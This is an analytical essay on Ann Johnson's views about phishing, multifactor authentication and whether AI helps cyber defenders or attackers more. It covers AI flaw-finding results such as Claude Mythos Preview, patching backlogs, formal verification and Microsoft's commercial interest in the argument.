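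Johnson's best advice on fake voices, which predates most of them, is never to act on an incoming call or email. She tells her family to say politely that they will call back, then use the number on the bank card or the bank's website. She told Bittner that about ten years earlier her husband had phoned her in a panic because a caller wanted $500 to settle a tax audit and had tried to stop him from ringing back. Calling back works however good the imitation is, because nobody has to judge whether the voice is real. In its summary of the 2026 Digital Defense Report, Microsoft (2026) recommends much the same shift, from implicit trust to "explicit verification".

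### What authentication can and cannot stop

Johnson told Elazari that she recommends MFA "100% of the time" for everyone who uses an organisation's systems, and compared it to using a PIN at a cash machine. Microsoft's figures show that MFA blocks over 99% of unauthorised access attempts, but most of those attempts are presumably crude guesses at passwords. Tycoon2FA's customers used the kind of attack that gets past MFA.

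The stronger kind is *phishing-resistant* MFA, such as a passkey. The user's phone or computer stores a secret and uses it only at the genuine site's address, so the user has nothing to type into a fake page. When Troy Hunt was phished, his password manager did not fill in his password on the fake Mailchimp page. This was a warning, but he was tired and copied the password across by hand, which he could not have done with a passkey. Microsoft's 2026 summary lists phishing-resistant MFA and passkeys among the best safeguards against attack.

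Johnson already backed this approach in 2022, when she praised FIDO2, the technical standard behind it. She also saw why people were slow to adopt it. She had three authenticator apps on her phone, and her husband, who had worked in technology, was furious when she made him confirm his identity twice in one app. She told Rhysider that her family "almost fired" her for asking them to put their phones in lockdown mode while travelling. She concluded that stronger authentication will spread only when it is easy to use, which seems right and is more useful than telling people to be careful.

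Some tricks get round a passkey. In *device code phishing*, an attacker starts signing in on their own device, receives a short code, and persuades the victim to enter it on a sign-in page. If the page is genuine, the victim's passkey works normally and the attacker's device is signed in. Of the device code phishing cases Microsoft saw in the year covered by the 2025 report, 93% came in the second half. ClickFix doesn't need a sign-in, because the victim runs the malicious command.

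Johnson is therefore right that technology will not remove people from the problem, but the evidence that awareness will protect them is weaker. Elazari described a cheap way to raise awareness, a weekly contest in which employees submit phishing emails they have spotted and the most convincing one wins a prize. That probably helps, since one person who reports an email can warn everyone else. But Hunt has spent years studying how people lose their passwords, and he still gave his away when he was jet-lagged. If one in a hundred of Microsoft's roughly 200,000 employees is that tired on a given morning, an attacker has about 2,000 such people to target.

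## Whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers

Johnson has made her optimistic case in pieces, mostly in her 2017 interview at the Interpol congress and her 2025 conversation with Corey Quinn. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Attackers and defenders both have AI.
2. Security is "a big data problem". An organisation under attack probably holds the data that would reveal the attack, but its staff cannot see all of it or work through it in time.
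3. AI can read that data faster and automate "90, 95%" of the work, which frees skilled people for the hardest tasks.
4. Defenders can therefore keep pace.

Johnson told Quinn on Last Week in AWS that AI could already do this, and that the remaining work was implementation and architecture.

She also told Microsoft's interviewer in 2017 that even the most expensive products were wasted on a company without "security hygiene", by which she meant routine work such as installing updates, limiting administrators' powers and not sharing the passwords that control a network. She wanted companies to assume that someone had already broken in. By her figures, companies in Asia then took about 500 days on average to notice an intruder, compared with 100 in the United States.

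### Whether the signs are in the data

Some recent evidence supports Johnson's view of security as a data problem. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker took over a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. Microsoft's *AI-powered defense for an AI-accelerated threat landscape* says the same model did substantially better than earlier models on the company's test of detection engineering, the work of writing rules that detect attacks.

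Johnson's successor co-signed the opening statement of Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report, which attributes security leaders' difficulties to the growing complexity of the systems they protect and says, as Johnson does, that they no longer lack information. That premise fits Microsoft, her employer, better than it fits a dental practice. Microsoft collects more than 165 trillion security signals a day, whereas a dental practice may keep hardly any records of who signed in to what.

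Johnson acknowledged two gaps. Oil rigs, factory lines and hospitals depend on devices that their owners cannot easily replace, patch or isolate from the network. She also wanted AI to get "better signal" from these devices, which implies that the data are not good enough yet.

The other gap is in managing the identities of programs and devices, which use credentials to prove what they are to other systems, much as an employee uses a password. Johnson said the industry was "pretty decent" at managing human identities and "lousy" at managing machine and service identities. Storm-0940 later misused this kind of credential. When an attacker signs in as a genuine application, the log records a valid sign-in that looks like normal activity.

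### Automating 90 or 95% of the work

Johnson gave no measurement to support her figure for automation. If a security team receives 10,000 alerts a day and AI handles 95% of them, the team has 500 left to read. But if the AI wrongly dismisses one in a thousand of the other 9,500, it misses nine or ten real attacks a day. That could still be an improvement, since a team with 10,000 alerts leaves many of them unread, but it depends on the AI's error rate, which Johnson did not mention.

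Johnson knows that AI makes mistakes. In June 2025 she told Yonatan Zunger, on her Microsoft show, about a colleague who responded to an expert's diagnosis of a hard problem with a different answer from Copilot, the company's AI assistant. The expert replied, very politely, that Copilot's answer was not entirely right. Zunger recommended treating AI like a clever new recruit who is occasionally very wrong. He said a company should first automate mechanical tasks, then let the system suggest actions, and only later let it act alone. Johnson praised this advice as pragmatic, but it is hard to reconcile with what she told Quinn a few months earlier, that 90 or 95% automation was already possible.

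A year later, early users of the strongest models still found that people had to direct them and check their results, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Those users were mostly looking for software flaws, which is harder than sorting routine alerts, so Johnson's figure may be more accurate for alerts.

### Dawn Song's case that attackers gain more

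On 17 February 2026 Johnson interviewed Dawn Song about her research on AI models that find *zero-days*, flaws that a program's makers do not know about. According to Microsoft's notes on the episode, Song also described how AI helps defenders automate patching.

Song had explained her reasoning three months earlier in a talk, *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity* (Song, 2025). She described CyberGym, her group's test, in which an AI agent has to write inputs that trigger more than 1,500 known flaws in almost 200 widely used open-source programs. With one try at each flaw, Anthropic's Sonnet 4 triggered about 18%, and Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, about 28%. When Anthropic allowed thirty tries, the success rate rose to nearly 67%. Agents also found 35 zero-days, often for a few dollars each, in programs that developers had been testing with automated tools for years.

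The same skills help defenders, but Song thought attackers would gain more in the near term. An attacker needs only one attack that works, while a defender has to fix every flaw. Fixing flaws is also slow, and she cited an estimate that hospitals take an average of 471 days to install a fix. In December 2025, Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, also saw the balance moving towards attackers (Frazier and Withers, 2025, *Caleb Withers on the Cybersecurity Frontier in the Age of AI*).

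Johnson accepts much of this. "If you have one hole, they find it," she told Quinn about Microsoft's own systems. In Afternoon Cyber Tea's *The Power of Partnership in Cyber Defense* (2025), she brought up the long life of refinery equipment. Her guest, Igor Tsyganskiy, said a refinery may keep a machine for 30 or 50 years, while attackers might replace their software every month or so, and probably faster with AI. He wanted to make attacks on Microsoft as expensive as possible. Zero-days that cost a few dollars work against that aim, which Johnson said she also heard from customers.

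Her best answer is her old advice to assume a breach. An attacker may get in through one hole, but must then reach the payroll server without setting off any alarm. At that stage the defender needs to succeed only once, and reading data quickly helps. The defender must also respond quickly, because an alarm that someone reads on Monday morning is little use if an AI agent finished the attack on Saturday night.

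### The head start from Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried to give defenders AI that attackers did not have. On 7 April 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged too dangerous for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations, including Microsoft, to secure their software.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, concluded that the model's ability to write *exploits*, code that takes advantage of a flaw, was about seven months ahead of the trend. The review's conclusion was less certain on how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. Glasswing's partners reported many more flaws, but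 spending on the search had also surged.

Defenders used the head start to fix flaws in their software. Techzine's *Anthropic’s Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. A release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had over five times the usual number of patches.

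The advantage did not last long. By mid-May, Axios had reported tests suggesting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as good at finding flaws and writing exploits. Google (2026) testified to Congress in June that it had discovered criminals using an AI model to help find and weaponize a zero-day, which they had planned to use against many victims at once. Google added that attackers did not need the newest models, because weaker ones could find flaws when run inside purpose-built software.

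That month the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep such abilities from attackers. Johnson's remark, "so do the bad guys," had again proved correct within about two months.

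### More flaws than people can fix

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), the scans had found 23,019 possible flaws by 22 May. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 and confirmed 1,726, or about 91%. The projects' maintainers had received 1,596 reports, and 97 fixes were in place.

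If the same share of the remaining 21,119 were real, there would be about 19,000 more flaws that nobody outside Anthropic had checked. The true number is probably lower, since reviewers tend to start with the most convincing cases. The number of fixes was also bound to be low so soon after the reports went out, but Anthropic itself blamed a shortage of people to do the checking. Johnson hoped AI would free skilled people for the hardest tasks, but here it created more of those tasks than they could handle.

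Mozilla did much better because it controls Firefox's code, employs people to repair it and can send updates straight to users. A hospital has to wait for its suppliers, then find a time when it can safely take a scanner out of use. In its advice on AI-driven attacks, Microsoft similarly distinguishes between customers of its cloud services, for whom it installs fixes itself, and those who run its products on their own machines and must keep up with every update. Each published patch also gives attackers a clue to the flaw it fixes, which they can exploit on machines that have not been updated. AI therefore helps some defenders far more than others, and the hospital could end up worse off because its suppliers have become better at finding flaws.

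### Proving that a program is safe

Song ended her conversation with Johnson hopeful about *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a program cannot fail in a particular way. It could remove the attacker's advantage for that kind of failure, because a defender who has proved that no such flaw exists doesn't need to search for each one. In her talk, Song called building secure software this way the most effective defence in the long run.

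Song wants AI to do much of this work by proving theorems about programs and helping to write code that comes with a proof of its security. For now this is a proposal. Her evidence that AI can find flaws comes from tests on real software, but she gave no comparable results for proofs in her talk.

If AI can do this for software in everyday use, defenders could gain more from it than attackers in the long run. But a proof covers only what it states, so proving that a program cannot crash with a memory error does not rule out other mistakes. Nor can a proof about code stop an attacker from persuading a help-desk clerk to reset a password.

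### Recovery, shared intelligence and regulation

Johnson wrote in *Cyber resilience begins before the crisis* that AI "will not stop a cyber incident from happening" but can improve the speed and quality of the response. She does not expect defenders to keep everyone out, so they can keep pace in her sense by recovering quickly. A company that loses its computers on Monday and is trading again on Wednesday has kept pace, even though the attacker got in.

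Most of her advice in that article concerns people. She says a company should have a plan in plain language that sets out who declares an emergency, who makes decisions and who speaks to regulators, customers and staff. It should also have a way to communicate without email, which may be among the first things to fail. Lawyers, managers and press officers should rehearse alongside the technicians. In 2017 she also told companies to keep proper backups. This advice applies whether or not the attacker used AI, so it remains useful even if her forecast about AI is wrong.

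She also thinks companies cannot defend themselves alone. In The Segment's *Strengthening Our Collective Defense with Ann Johnson*, she said "collective defense" was the only way to beat attackers and that the industry needed to get "a lot better" at it. Amy Hogan-Burney gave her an example on The CyberWire. Microsoft had taken down RaccoonO365, a phishing service whose victims included many hospitals, with help from a health-care security group, Cloudflare and Chainalysis. Cloudflare, an internet company, had unknowingly hosted part of the service, and Chainalysis helped trace the money.

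Johnson told Hogan-Burney that some regulation was necessary but that separate rules from every government would create "a tremendous amount of conflicts". A company breached in three countries may have to meet three reporting deadlines while still trying to get the intruder out. Common rules would save it time, though nobody has shown how much safer they would make it. They would also save Microsoft money, and the company argues for them in *Why international alignment of cybersecurity regulations needs to be a priority*.

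### Microsoft's interest in the argument

Johnson's employer, Microsoft, sold AI security products, so it stood to gain if customers believed that AI would protect them. Uren (2026), in the Lawfare column *Microsoft Forgoes Its Secure Future*, feared that the company's goal was now "not to make secure products, so much as to sell security products". The column did not mention Johnson.

Uren argued that Microsoft took its own security seriously only under government pressure. In April 2024 an American review board blamed a "cascade of security failures" for a Chinese break-in that reached the email of senior US policymakers. The next month Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told staff to put security above all else. The Trump administration later disbanded the board. When Nadella replaced his head of security with Hayete Gallot in February 2026, Uren noticed that the announcement contained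 praise for Gallot's record of bringing products to market but nothing about the importance of actual security.

That last point is overstated, since Nadella called security a core priority and "mission critical work". But Uren was right about the emphasis, because Nadella's evidence of momentum in security was progress with the company's AI security agents, strong adoption of another product and growing numbers of customers. Johnson had told Quinn in 2025 that the equivalent of 34,000 full-time staff were working on Microsoft's security drive, and the company listed 35,000 security engineers in its 2026 report. The two figures may not cover the same jobs, and neither measures how secure the products are, but neither suggests that Microsoft had stopped trying.

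Much of Johnson's advice would earn Microsoft nothing, because a company can stop sharing passwords, install updates and rehearse for an emergency without buying anything. She also agreed with Quinn that companies relabel old products as AI, and said "every vendor" at the industry's big conference did it, without exempting Microsoft.

The objection is stronger against her claim about automation. Microsoft sells AI tools for the work she said AI could automate, and she offered no results from a trial or a customer to support the figure of 90 or 95%. A buyer should ask for those results and for the number of real attacks the system missed.
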